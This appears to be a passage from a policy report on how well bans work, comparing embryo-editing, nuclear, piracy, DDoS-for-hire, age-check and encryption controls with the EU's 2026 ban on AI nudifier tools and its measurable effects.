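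He Jiankui broke Chinese guidelines, but no Chinese criminal law specifically covered his case, so a court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. It also found that his team had forged ethics documents, and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. Since 2021, implanting an edited embryo has been a specific crime in China.

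Nobody has confirmed the birth of another edited child. Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but he doesn't appear to have started a pregnancy after the health ministry called such work premature. This record is impressive because many laboratories can attempt the technique, but detection is weak. He Jiankui's experiment became known because journalists were investigating it and because he wanted to be famous for it. A clinic that secretly edited one embryo for a rich couple might never be discovered.

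The ban also had little demand to suppress. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can already test several embryos and choose a healthy one. TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie* quotes Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, who thinks editing would help only "a fraction of a fraction of a fraction". Some of those couples have a strong reason to want editing, such as when both parents carry two copies of a harmful variant, so every embryo would inherit the disease.

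Companies now hope to serve them. Preventive, in San Francisco, announced about $30 million in funding in 2025, and the entrepreneur Cathy Tie launched Origin Genomics in New York in March 2026. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes how Origin tests its editing tools on stem cells from embryos donated by affected families. Origin isn't making babies. That would be illegal in the United States, where Congress has barred the drug regulator since late 2015 from considering an application. Tie wants public funding and a legal route to clinical use.

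These companies have investors and named founders, so they have good reason to seek to change the law before they sell anything. Better technology helps their case. Centrum.cz's *Vědci opravili gen v lidském embryu* reports that scientists rewrote a single DNA letter in one-cell embryos and in some cases changed every copy of the target gene. They also found unintended changes elsewhere, differences between cells in the same embryo, and occasional damage to chromosomes. As these faults become rarer, the safety argument for the ban will weaken, and legislatures may repeal it long before many people break it.

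### How far the nuclear analogy holds for AI

Heads of AI companies have proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA, but AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the idea. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody can get without them. The closest equivalent in AI is advanced chips, but smugglers have already taken many of them to China. The article also predicts that Chinese firms will eventually learn to make their own.

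Other critics of the analogy are more optimistic about controlling chips. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) count the need for a physical input as one of the few fortunate similarities, since the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the computing power needed for advanced models. But chips are a weaker bottleneck than uranium, because large numbers of them are needed mainly for the first copy of a model. Someone who steals a bomb design still has to find uranium, while someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it.

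Klyman and Piliero also point to a line between civil and military uses of nuclear technology. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which can run power stations on imported fuel without enriching uranium. AI systems have no such line, because the same model that helps a chemist find a drug might help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is blurrier than they suggest. France reprocesses spent fuel for its power industry, and the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90%, which is bomb grade, is done by the time it reaches the level ordinary reactors use. But inspectors can measure enrichment, and a figure such as 4.5% or 60% shows how close the uranium is to bomb grade. Training compute is a much rougher guide to danger. In this respect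 AI is closer to biology, where inspectors would have had to guess what a tank was for.

AI Frontiers points to another difference, which partly favours AI controls. A country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even an old, crude one transforms its position. AI gains value by degrees, so keeping a rival's models a generation behind achieves something even if the rival can still build AI. But no single event comparable to a nuclear test would reveal that someone has crossed a line. The article accepts that superintelligence might be an exception, though it describes the concept as ambiguous and unproven.

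The number of actors is different too. Klyman and Piliero cite a count of notable AI models from 2023, in which companies had built 51 and governments two. An AI treaty therefore has to get governments to restrain companies they may rely on for economic growth, whereas a nuclear treaty has to restrain the governments themselves. Restraining the users of AI is harder than restraining the developers of the largest models, who are still few enough to list by name.

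The cost of building a dangerous AI system also falls much faster than the cost of building a nuclear weapon. Enriching uranium has become cheaper, and modern centrifuges use roughly a fiftieth of the electricity of the gas diffusion plants that made much of the early American bomb material. But that improvement took decades, and a country still needs a large plant and years of practice. Klyman and Piliero list the falling cost of AI among the main differences between the two technologies. According to AI Frontiers, export controls only give a country time before competitors catch up. For uranium, that time can last decades under nearly the same rules, whereas a fixed limit on chips will allow more capable AI models every year.

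## What happens when the banned thing is digital and can be copied?

A copy of a film, a computer program or an AI model's weights is complete in itself and costs almost nothing to make, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still has to build the bomb. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes, which a home connection of 100 megabits per second can download in under five hours.

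The closest precedents for AI bans are attempts to restrict other digital things, such as pirated films, cyberattacks for hire, online pornography and strong encryption. Most of these restrictions target websites, which somebody has to keep running, rather than the files themselves. Prevalence here means how often people use the restricted thing. Researchers mostly infer this from website visits or recorded attacks.

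### Blocking one pirate site or many

In 2012 British courts ordered six internet providers, which together served 98% of the market, to block The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular pirate site. The same providers had to block 19 more video sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. These orders made films harder to reach from a British connection but did not remove any from the internet.

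Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, treated the three waves as natural experiments. They used records from a company that pays people to let it track their online activity, including 24,620 people for the 2014 wave. The blocks applied to everyone in the country, which left no unaffected group, so they compared heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all. If the blocks had an effect, heavy users' behaviour should have changed most.

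Each wave cut visits to the blocked sites by roughly 80% to 95%. In 2012, however, Pirate Bay users moved to other pirate sites or used VPNs, services that can make someone appear to be in another country. Their use of legal subscription sites such as Netflix rose for a month at most. After the 2013 wave, affected users visited legal sites 8% more than they otherwise would have. After the 2014 wave, affected users visited legal sites 7% to 12% more and made fewer visits to the pirate sites that remained open.

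These gains are small compared with the amount of piracy. Before the 2014 wave, people who used the 53 sites 10 to 50 times a month averaged about 20 visits to them and 47 to other pirate sites. Afterwards they averaged about 4 visits to the 53 sites and 25 to the others. Their visits to legal sites rose only from 2.6 to 3.1 a month, so they still visited pirate sites about nine times as often as legal ones. Some of these changes would have happened without the blocks, but most of the lost pirate visits didn't turn into legal ones.

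Blocking many sites probably works better because it leaves fewer people with an alternative they already know. Someone who loses a favourite site has to find another, learn to use it and risk malware. Suppose a user knows three pirate sites and the authorities block each with probability b. The user then loses all three with probability b³. If the authorities block 10% of sites, one user in 1,000 loses all three. If they block half, one in eight does, and if they block 90%, almost three in four do. Under these assumptions, most of the benefit comes from the last sites the authorities block.

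Another possibility is that a large wave of blocks frightens people by showing that the authorities are serious. Danaher and colleagues think this is less likely because in 2013 visits fell at unblocked cyberlockers, which store files, but not at unblocked torrent sites, which help users share files with each other. Fear should have reduced both. Several of the blocked sites had listed links to cyberlockers, so without those lists the stored files became harder to find.

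This is a reasonable inference, but the 2013 data cover only ten groups of users, and under a stricter statistical test the rise in legal viewing that year is borderline significant (p = 0.08). Danaher and colleagues also followed people for only three months after each wave, so the effect may have faded later. The film industry's trade association gives money to their research centre, though the researchers say it had no control over the work.

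Earlier research suggests that it also matters whether the authorities remove the files themselves or only links to them. When the US government shut down Megaupload in 2012, it took more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material offline. Links to those files on other sites stopped working, and anyone replacing Megaupload would have had to upload a huge amount again. Hollywood studios' digital revenue rose by between 6.5% and 8.5%. By contrast, Kino.to, a popular German site, only listed links to films stored elsewhere. After it closed, new link sites appeared, piracy increased at other sites and legal viewing didn't rise.

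A cloud company that deleted its copy of a banned AI model would disable every service that depended on that copy. But anyone who had already downloaded the model could keep it, just as people could keep films they had downloaded from Megaupload after the site was shut down.

### Cyberattacks for hire

vDOS, the service that lost customers when it lost access to PayPal, was one of many "booters". For a few dollars a month, a booter lets someone with no technical skill flood a website or a rival gamer's home connection with traffic until it stops working. These are harms that add up, so even a temporary fall in attacks spares some victims.

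Booters often bounce traffic off badly configured servers. Researchers estimate the number of attacks each week by running decoy versions of these servers and recording attempts to use them. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues modelled the weekly totals from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for growth and seasonal changes. They found five periods when attacks fell well below the expected level, and matched each to an event.

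| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The website HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| A UK court sentences a teenager over vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police shut down the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| A US court sentences an author of the attack software Mirai, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 booter web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

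Collier and colleagues looked for falls in attacks first and explanations afterwards, so they could have attributed a coincidental fall to an event. For example, other things happened around the time of the Mirai sentencing, and the researchers found no consistent effect of court cases in general. Differences between countries make some of the other links more convincing. After Dutch police led the action against Webstresser, attacks fell in Germany and the United States but rose by 146% in the Netherlands, presumably in revenge.

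The longest effect followed the closure of a place where customers could find and compare booters, which is consistent with piracy, where the difficulty of finding copies also matters. Even so, a 30% fall for 13 weeks prevents only about 7.5% of a year's attacks, and a 21% fall for three weeks prevents about 1%. To reduce attacks much over a year, the police would have to keep repeating these operations, and the operations would have to remain effective.

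Taking down websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, known as booters, may reduce attacks only briefly. In December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examined four sets of attack records and logged visits to the seized addresses. Attacks fell by 20% to 40% for at most about six weeks. The takedown may not have caused the whole fall, because attacks often decline around Christmas.

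Of the 48 booters, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. Most used almost the same web address with a different ending. But the reopened sites received 80% to 90% fewer visits than the originals, and the other 23 booters never came back. The operation therefore did lasting damage to the businesses it hit, but the number of attacks recovered. New booters opened, and the two largest existing booters, which claimed more than half of all reported attacks, had survived. About a quarter of the internet addresses that tried to reach a seized booter tried more than one, so many customers already knew of alternatives.

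In May 2023 the police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, and the number of attacks hardly changed. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only the less committed operators. US authorities seized an address of one persistent service, NightmareStresser, in 2022 and took the service down again in September 2026, according to *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026). By then NightmareStresser was advertising itself as the longest-running platform of its kind.

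### Warning customers before they start

Police have also tried to reduce demand. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that told people searching for booters that these attacks are illegal. During 2017, attacks on British targets had grown about 60% as fast as attacks on American ones. While the adverts ran, attacks on British targets stopped growing, even though those on American targets grew faster than before. According to Vu and colleagues, the campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. Growth in Britain resumed about two months after the campaign ended.

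This result hasn't held up consistently elsewhere. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) compared six European countries that had seven similar campaigns between them with six others that had none. It found mixed effects and concluded that the campaigns weren't clearly effective in the short term. Small effects are hard to detect with this method because it groups attacks by the victim's country, while the adverts reach people in the attacker's country. In one booter's records, only 48% of attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands.

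The National Crime Agency also ran fake booters that warned anyone who registered. The sites drew about 7,000 visits in the two months around the 2022 takedown, but most of the interest faded after about a week. Attitudes may have changed for longer. HackForums users used to claim that booters were legal or that the police ignored them, but Vu and colleagues found that such claims had become much less common. Police have since expanded this approach. In April 2026 they warned more than 75,000 suspected customers, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026).

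Darknet markets, which sell drugs and other illegal goods on websites that hide their location, also recover from takedowns. For about two months, Operation Onymous, an international police action in 2014, reduced the number of active dealers and, to a smaller extent, drug use. Collier and colleagues, who summarise this research, report no long-term effect on trade. They also cite Isak Ladegaard's finding that publicity about a harsh sentence seemed to increase these markets' revenue.

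Police can sometimes exploit displacement. When they closed AlphaBay, a large darknet market, in 2017, many customers moved to a rival, Hansa, which Dutch police had secretly taken over and were using to collect information about its users.

### Age checks on pornography

Since 25 July 2025, websites that show pornography in the UK have had to check that visitors are adults, for example with a face scan or a credit card. Within two weeks, daily visits to Pornhub fell 47%, from about 3.6 million to 1.9 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Pornhub UK Traffic Falls 77% After Age Checks* (2025). By late October, Pornhub put the decline at about 77%.

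Nobody knows how much of this was displacement. One VPN company reported an 1,800% rise in British sign-ups immediately after the law took effect. British users who appear to be abroad because of a VPN drop out of the British figures, even if they watch as much as before. Other users seem to have moved to sites that ignore the law. Total visits to the 90 largest pornography sites fell by 23% between July and August, about half of Pornhub's early decline. The difference may be due to some users switching to other large sites, or Pornhub's users may have been more likely to give up or use a VPN.

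Both sides in the dispute have a commercial interest. Pornhub has complained that sites that obey such laws lose visitors to sites that don't. The Age Verification Providers Association, whose members sell age checks, argues in *No, UK porn use was not halved by age verification* that few adults stopped visiting the top sites. It attributes 12 percentage points of the 23% fall to VPNs, seven to children who could no longer get in, and only four to adults who gave up.

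This breakdown is weak evidence. AVPA got it from the chatbot Grok, which mostly guessed the effect of VPNs from reports of new sign-ups. ChatGPT, asked to check the answer, estimated that adults who gave up might account for 5 to 14 points.

The law's main purpose is to protect children, and total visits are weak evidence of whether it does. If most children don't use VPNs or look for obscure sites, the law could keep many of them away from pornography even if adults watched as much as ever. It could also fail, despite the 77% drop at Pornhub, if teenagers are better than adults at getting around the checks. To measure the effect on children, a study would have to follow individual users across websites, as Danaher and colleagues did with piracy, and include VPN users and children.

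### Encryption as an export

During most of the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Officials feared that criminals and foreign governments would use it to hide their communications. Companies could usually export only weak versions, often with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1997 a Berkeley student used around 250 computers to find the right one in three and a half hours. The 128-bit keys available to Americans have about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values.

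Foreigners could still get strong encryption. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. The government investigated him for three years but never charged him. His supporters later published the program's source code as a book, because the export rules allowed printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

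The controls mainly delayed strong encryption for people who used whatever came with their software. Netscape, for example, offered a strong version of its web browser to Americans and a weak one to most foreign users. The delay lasted several years for mass-market products, but people willing to look for PGP hardly had to wait. This probably helped American intelligence agencies read some ordinary communications, but there is no public estimate of how much it helped.

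The US government relaxed most of its restrictions on encryption exports in January 2000. By then foreign companies were selling their own encryption products, online shops needed better security, and American software firms were complaining about lost sales. Some courts had also ruled that the US Constitution protects computer code as speech. Many websites continued to support the weak encryption made for export, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still trick those sites into using it. The restrictions were meant for foreigners, but they had made Americans less secure too.

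Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, cite this history in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue against nonproliferation as the main defence against AI misuse, partly because restrictions meant to stop a few bad actors can also cut the public off from useful tools such as encryption, which became the basis of online banking and shopping. They also think open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a government trying to keep a capability scarce would need increasingly intrusive rules about who may release models and publish research. They would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from misuse.

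The comparison with encryption is persuasive about copying but less so about production. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, whereas training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips. Governments therefore have a better chance of limiting who creates the first copy of a dangerous model than they had with encryption. Encryption is also mainly defensive, so the case for restricting it is weaker than the case for restricting an AI model that helps people make biological weapons, even if both are equally easy to copy.

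### Services, standing blocks and private copies

The British piracy blocks may have kept working longer than the booter takedowns partly because internet providers apply a block every day, while a seizure happens once. A booter's operator can register a new address within hours. The Google adverts also seem to have worked only about as long as police paid for them. An AI ban that relied on occasional raids would probably have brief effects, while one that required internet providers, app stores and payment companies to continuously refuse service might do better, if they kept up with new addresses.

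How easily an operator can replace a closed AI service also depends on who has the model. If the authorities seize the only copy of the weights, a rival has to train another model, which is much harder than registering a new web address. But many nudifiers, which are AI tools that turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, run on open-weight models, so a new operator can download the same model and reopen the service. Similarly, Collier and colleagues note that the source code of many booters has leaked, so someone starting one doesn't have to write it.

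People who run a downloaded model on their own computers don't need an online service. Suppose 95% of a banned model's use goes through websites and 5% happens on private computers. If a broad, permanent block stopped 80% of the website use, total use would fall by 76%, and a harm that adds up with each use would fall by about as much. The block would not affect the private users, so it would not stop one of them from using the model to cause a catastrophe.

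## What have bans on AI tools for fake nude images achieved so far?

On 2 December 2026, the European Union began to apply a ban on nudifiers, AI tools that make fake nude images. This is the clearest real-world test so far of a ban on a class of AI system, because nudifiers are easy to recognise and researchers had already been estimating visits to the main websites for more than a year. It will also show how much a ban can achieve against services that often run on open-weight models, which governments can't recall.

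Prevalence here means how often people use nudifiers. The best measure would be the number of fake images or victims, but nobody counts either regularly, so most evidence comes from data on website visits.

### What the EU forbids

The ban adds two entries to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. One covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexual activity, without the person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material.

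A provider breaks the law by offering a system in the EU intended for either purpose. It can also break the law by offering an ordinary image generator if users can predictably get such material from it without significant technical modification and the provider hasn't taken adequate safety measures. The European Parliament and Council mention cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. They expect these measures to match the state of the art, so a filter that is adequate today may not be in two years. An image generator with good safeguards stays legal even if somebody occasionally bypasses them to produce a fake nude.

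A company that openly sells nudification will find this exception harder to use. It needs a reliable way to get and demonstrate the consent of the person in the photo, and a box for the user to tick is unlikely to be enough.

The ban does not apply to images in which the intimate parts are covered, although the outrage that led to it was partly about a fake image of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which summarises a Politico report. The AI Act also exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the case of a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate falls under national criminal law. A separate EU directive requires member states to criminalise creating and distributing such images, but they have until June 2027 to do so, according to EUobserver's *What is Europe doing about deepfake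 porn?*

According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amended law, the maximum fine is the usual one for prohibited practices, €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A nudifier business with a turnover of €5 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €350,000. If it expected to gain more than that from European customers, the fine alone wouldn't deter it even if punishment were certain, though an order to withdraw the product might cost it more.

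National authorities will police most nudifiers. The EU's AI Office is responsible when a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, or when the system is part of a very large platform, such as the chatbot Grok on the social network X. UA.News reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had no AI Act regulator when the ban took effect, and that appointments in eleven countries were temporary. If a national authority asks the AI Office to take on a case, the office has up to four months to answer.

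On the ban's first day, the Commission used another law, the Digital Services Act, to ask four intermediaries (Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta) what they were doing to keep nudifiers off their services, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. It is also consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so companies don't yet have its final view of what the ban requires.

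### British and American law

Britain has gone further against individual users. Since 6 February 2026, it has been a crime there to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else for one, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026). The UK government says the Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April, also makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer a nudifier. But the Act is taking effect in stages, and only some provisions were in force by July, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

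The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) also creates an offence for AI models optimised to make child sexual abuse material. The offence concerns the model itself, so it could apply to a file on somebody's computer as well as to a website.

Britain's age checks for pornography have had little effect on nudifiers so far. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 163 websites with nudifying tools accessible from the UK in April 2026, and only two verified that users were adults.

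US federal law focuses on the images. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The act can limit how far an image spreads, but it doesn't ban the tools used to make it, and a perpetrator may have shown the image to much of a school before anyone asks a platform to delete it.

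### The first day of the EU ban

On the morning the EU ban took effect, two journalists at Indicator, a publication about digital deception, checked the ten most visited nudifier websites and found that nine were still accessible from Germany and Italy (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). In October the sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU and more than 38 million worldwide.

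The journalists also tested ten sites with a photorealistic image of a person who doesn't exist, to avoid using a real person's photo without consent. None of the sites rejected it because of its content. Eight began undressing the figure without payment, and six displayed a nude result for free. The sites' main precaution was apparently a checkbox or pop-up requiring users to confirm that they had consent.

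This test doesn't prove that any site broke the law, because it used an invented person and the ban protects only identifiable people. A site could treat real faces more carefully, though that seems unlikely if it relies on checkboxes. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need either to see fully how nudifiers process photos or to have legal permission to test them with real photos donated for the purpose.

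These figures are a baseline and don't yet show what the ban has achieved. The visits date from before the ban, and regulators had no time to close a website by the ban's first morning. The audit shows that most of the largest sites hadn't left Europe in advance, although the EU had adopted the ban in July.

### What earlier lawsuits and warnings did

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudifier websites in August 2024, and the case later grew to cover 22. Mantzarlis interviewed him eighteen months after the suit was filed for *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (2026). Eleven of the sites had shut down, "at least in California", and two defendants had settled. Chiu expected to win by default against at least three others. His qualification matters because a site that blocks only Californian visitors can still operate elsewhere.

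One of those three defendants, Itai Tech, also broke British law. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, fined it £50,000 for failing to check ages on its nudifier, which the company had withdrawn from the UK soon after the investigation began, according to Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators*. An official warning led the company behind three other popular nudifiers to withdraw them from Australia, where they had been getting about 100,000 visits a month. Someone with a VPN can probably still reach these tools, but many schoolchildren who want to play a cruel joke may not bother.

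Lawsuits are also slow because the defendants are hard to find. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue describes a leading nudifier whose operator has company registrations in England and Belize and terms of service under Estonian law. Victims can rarely help identify them because, according to Chiu, it is almost impossible to tell which website made an image.

These closures haven't visibly reduced total traffic. Indicator tracked ten leading nudifiers that together received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. One of the best known, Clothoff, had 1.98 million visits, over twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. Lakatos and Mantzarlis, who reviewed 85 nudifier websites, called the industry "remarkably resilient". Traffic might have grown faster without the legal pressure, but there is no unaffected group of websites for comparison.

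### Why the traffic figures don't form a series

Indicator's ten sites had 10 million visits in October 2025, and its ten sites in October 2026 had 38 million. This doesn't necessarily mean that use almost quadrupled, because the two lists may contain different websites. A new list of the ten most popular sites includes whichever ones have grown, while keeping the same list would miss newcomers.

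Other published counts differ even more. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 31 sites in earlier work and 181 in 2026. Its 2026 study also cites a 2023 count by Graphika, a company that analyses social networks.

| Source | Websites | Period | Monthly traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika | 34 | One month in 2023 | 24 million unique visitors |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | 31 | May 2025 | 20.7 million visits |
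| Indicator | 10 | October 2025 | Over 10 million visits |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | 181 | December 2025 to March 2026 | 40.1 million unique visitors |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | The 10 largest of those 181 | December 2025 to February 2026 | About 54 million visits |
| Mantzarlis | 10 | October 2026 | Over 38 million visits |

A visitor who returns five times counts as five visits, so visits and visitors aren't interchangeable. Definitions also vary, as the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's 2026 list includes face-swapping tools, clothes-changing tools and general image editors without proper safeguards, while Indicator looks at sites that sell nudification.

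Neither the two top-ten lists from 2026 nor Indicator's figures from two Octobers justify a conclusion about how traffic has changed. Comparing the lists would suggest a 30% fall since last winter, while comparing Indicator's figures would suggest that traffic had nearly quadrupled. The 2026 figures also come from Similarweb, which estimates traffic with models instead of counting it directly.

### App stores and Grok

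App stores have had more success, though not at the first attempt. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, identified 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store that could digitally undress women. People had downloaded them more than 705 million times, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. Downloads are a poor measure of how many fake nudes people made with the apps, because the apps may have other uses and people often download an app without using it much.

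The stores deleted most of these apps. In March the Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found many nudifiers in both stores by searching for common terms, so either new ones had appeared or the stores had missed some. In June the same searches found none. Apps marketed as photo editors or face-swappers can still make fake nudes, and a search for "undress" won't find them.

The largest reduction at any single service was probably at Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, as 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026) reports. This works out at roughly 11,000 an hour, while Euronews (2026) gives 6,700 an hour for early January. The estimates may cover different days or define "sexualised" differently, and both could include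 bikini pictures that the EU ban permits.

After a public backlash, X limited access to paying users on 9 January and added safeguards against undressing on 14 January. There seems to be no comparable count of images from the following months. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue instead counted public posts that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. It found more than 428,000 from November to the start of April, most of them between the end of December and 11 January, which implies roughly 15,000 a day at the peak. In all of March there were about 15,000, and Grok appeared to have stopped producing the requested images.

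Requests therefore fell by around 97%. Some of that drop would have happened anyway as the fad and the news coverage faded. The count also excludes private use of Grok, and nobody knows how many people moved to nudifier websites. But if Grok did stop complying, the number of images must have fallen more steeply than the number of requests. X could change Grok's behavior within days because the image generator ran on company servers.

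### Chokepoints

The dedicated nudifiers depend on a fairly small number of ordinary technology companies, most of which have not yet cut them off.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 104 of the 181 websites it studied used Cloudflare, which delivers web pages and protects sites from attack, and another 28 used the hosting company Vercel. Lakatos and Mantzarlis traced 62 of the 85 sites they studied to Amazon or Cloudflare, and found that 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue says there is no suggestion that the infrastructure companies know whom they are serving.

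On the first day of the EU ban, the big nudifiers still relied on Cloudflare and Google, Mantzarlis found. Nobody has tested what would happen if these companies all withdrew at once. Operators could probably move to other hosts quickly, and many already run several websites in case one goes down. Losing Google sign-in would disrupt them less, but it would add a step for casual users who don't want to give an email address and password.

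The payment services Square, Stripe and PayPal appear on 39, 25 and 20 of the 181 sites, in that order, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue didn't check whether the sites could take payments through them. Its researchers examined 28 sites more closely and found that card payments often went through cryptocurrency intermediaries. At least four sites accepted Telegram Stars, a currency that users of the messaging app Telegram can buy through Apple or Google. One site recruited people to accept customers' money through their personal accounts on services such as Venmo and Revolut.

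Operators have already partly escaped the pressure on payments, though their workarounds may still drive away customers, as happened to vDOS when it lost PayPal. Payment controls work by making the business less profitable. They can't stop a first-time user who only wants one picture, because most nudifiers give new users between one and five free images.

**Advertising and search.** Indicator found more than 25,000 adverts for nudifiers on Meta's platforms in 2025. Meta promised in June 2025 to act against them, but Mantzarlis found adverts there in December 2026 for the company behind one of the sites. Removing all of these adverts would directly prevent few visits, since display adverts accounted for only 2.7% of traffic to the ten largest sites studied by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. Search engines accounted for 25%, links from other websites for 16% and social media for under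 4%.

Just over half of visits came from people who went straight to the site. They must have heard about it somewhere first, so these percentages probably understate how much search and advertising matter for recruiting users. When the researchers searched for nudifiers, Google, Bing and Yahoo all linked to them on the first page of results, while six leading chatbots, including Grok, refused to list any. Restricting search results therefore looks like a promising way to limit access that companies have barely used.

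Telegram has had less success against the nudifier bots on its platform, which are automated accounts that alter photos to make people appear nude. It has removed some after media reports, but new ones quickly replaced them. Some bots' descriptions include where users can go if the bot disappears.

### Models that people already have

None of these chokepoints affects someone who runs a model at home. Many nudifiers use freely downloadable image models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, and at least two of the sites in Mantzarlis's audit sent photos to a model labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) also lets users adapt an image model to reproduce a particular person by adding a small file trained on a handful of photographs. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue reports that researchers have found nearly 35,000 such adapted models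 of real people available for download since late 2022.

On 4chan, an anonymous message board, users share guides to the whole process. They download the software, make the images on their own computers and post the results.

The EU ban only partly covers open-weight models. A developer is responsible for fake nudes that people can predictably get from a model "without requiring significant technical modification". It is unclear whether adding a small LoRA file counts as a significant modification. If it does, the original developer is probably not liable, and regulators would have to pursue whoever made the file, often an anonymous user. If it doesn't, developers of legitimate open models could become liable for how others use them. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German advocacy group, warned before the ban that it could reach further than intended into open-source AI, and wanted liability to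 fall on companies that neither build in safeguards nor correct misuse.

Even if private copies of the tools remain untouched, fewer casual users would mean fewer victims, because the total harm grows with the number of people using them. According to Indicator's history of the problem, fake nudes mostly targeted prominent women until 2023, when new tools let people with no technical skill target anyone using a single photo. Cases in schools then appeared in many countries. Making the tools harder to use should prevent some cases if their ease of use caused many of them.

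Suppose 1,000 people would each make a fake nude of one acquaintance, 900 of them through websites and 100 on their own computers. A ban makes half of the website users stop using the sites, but a tenth of those get somebody else to make the image. The ban then spares 405 people, about 40% of the would-be victims, even though it stops nobody who uses their own computer.

The proportion who find a substitute could be higher. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's sample, 43% of posts from one 4chan board were explicit requests for nudified images, and skilled users often fulfil these requests to win admiration instead of money. One skilled user can replace a website for many people. A public request is also likely to hurt the victim more, since strangers see the photo and sometimes the victim's name. Still, asking strangers takes more effort and offers less privacy than using a website,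 so many casual users probably won't ask.

### What to measure in 2027

To test whether the EU ban reduces the use of nudifier websites, researchers should compare traffic inside and outside the EU. Suppose by October 2027 European visits to the largest nudifiers have fallen from 6.3 million to 4.4 million, a 30% drop, while visits from elsewhere have grown by 20%. If European traffic would otherwise have grown at the same rate, it would have reached about 7.6 million, so the ban would have cut it by 42%. Researchers would have to follow the original ten sites and update the list every month, or they would mistake a move to new websites for a fall in use. They would also need to estimate VPN use, as with age checks on pornography. Britain is a poor comparison because its law is changing at the same time.

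Repeating Indicator's audit would show whether the sites have closed, blocked Europeans or improved their safeguards. Testers would need donated photos of real people to check the safeguards. Regulators could also publish how long a closed site stays closed and whether the same operator opens another. Counting downloads of LoRA files for making nudes, and requests on boards such as 4chan, would give some idea of how many people are turning to models run on their own computers.

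Surveys would come closest to measuring the harm itself, particularly if they asked teenagers whether anyone had made a fake nude of them in the past twelve months. In a Save the Children survey in Spain, which Lakatos and Mantzarlis cite, one in five young people reported that this had happened to them before they turned 18. That figure would stay high for years even if nobody made another fake nude, because past victims would still answer yes.

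## Do export controls on chips limit who can build the most capable models?

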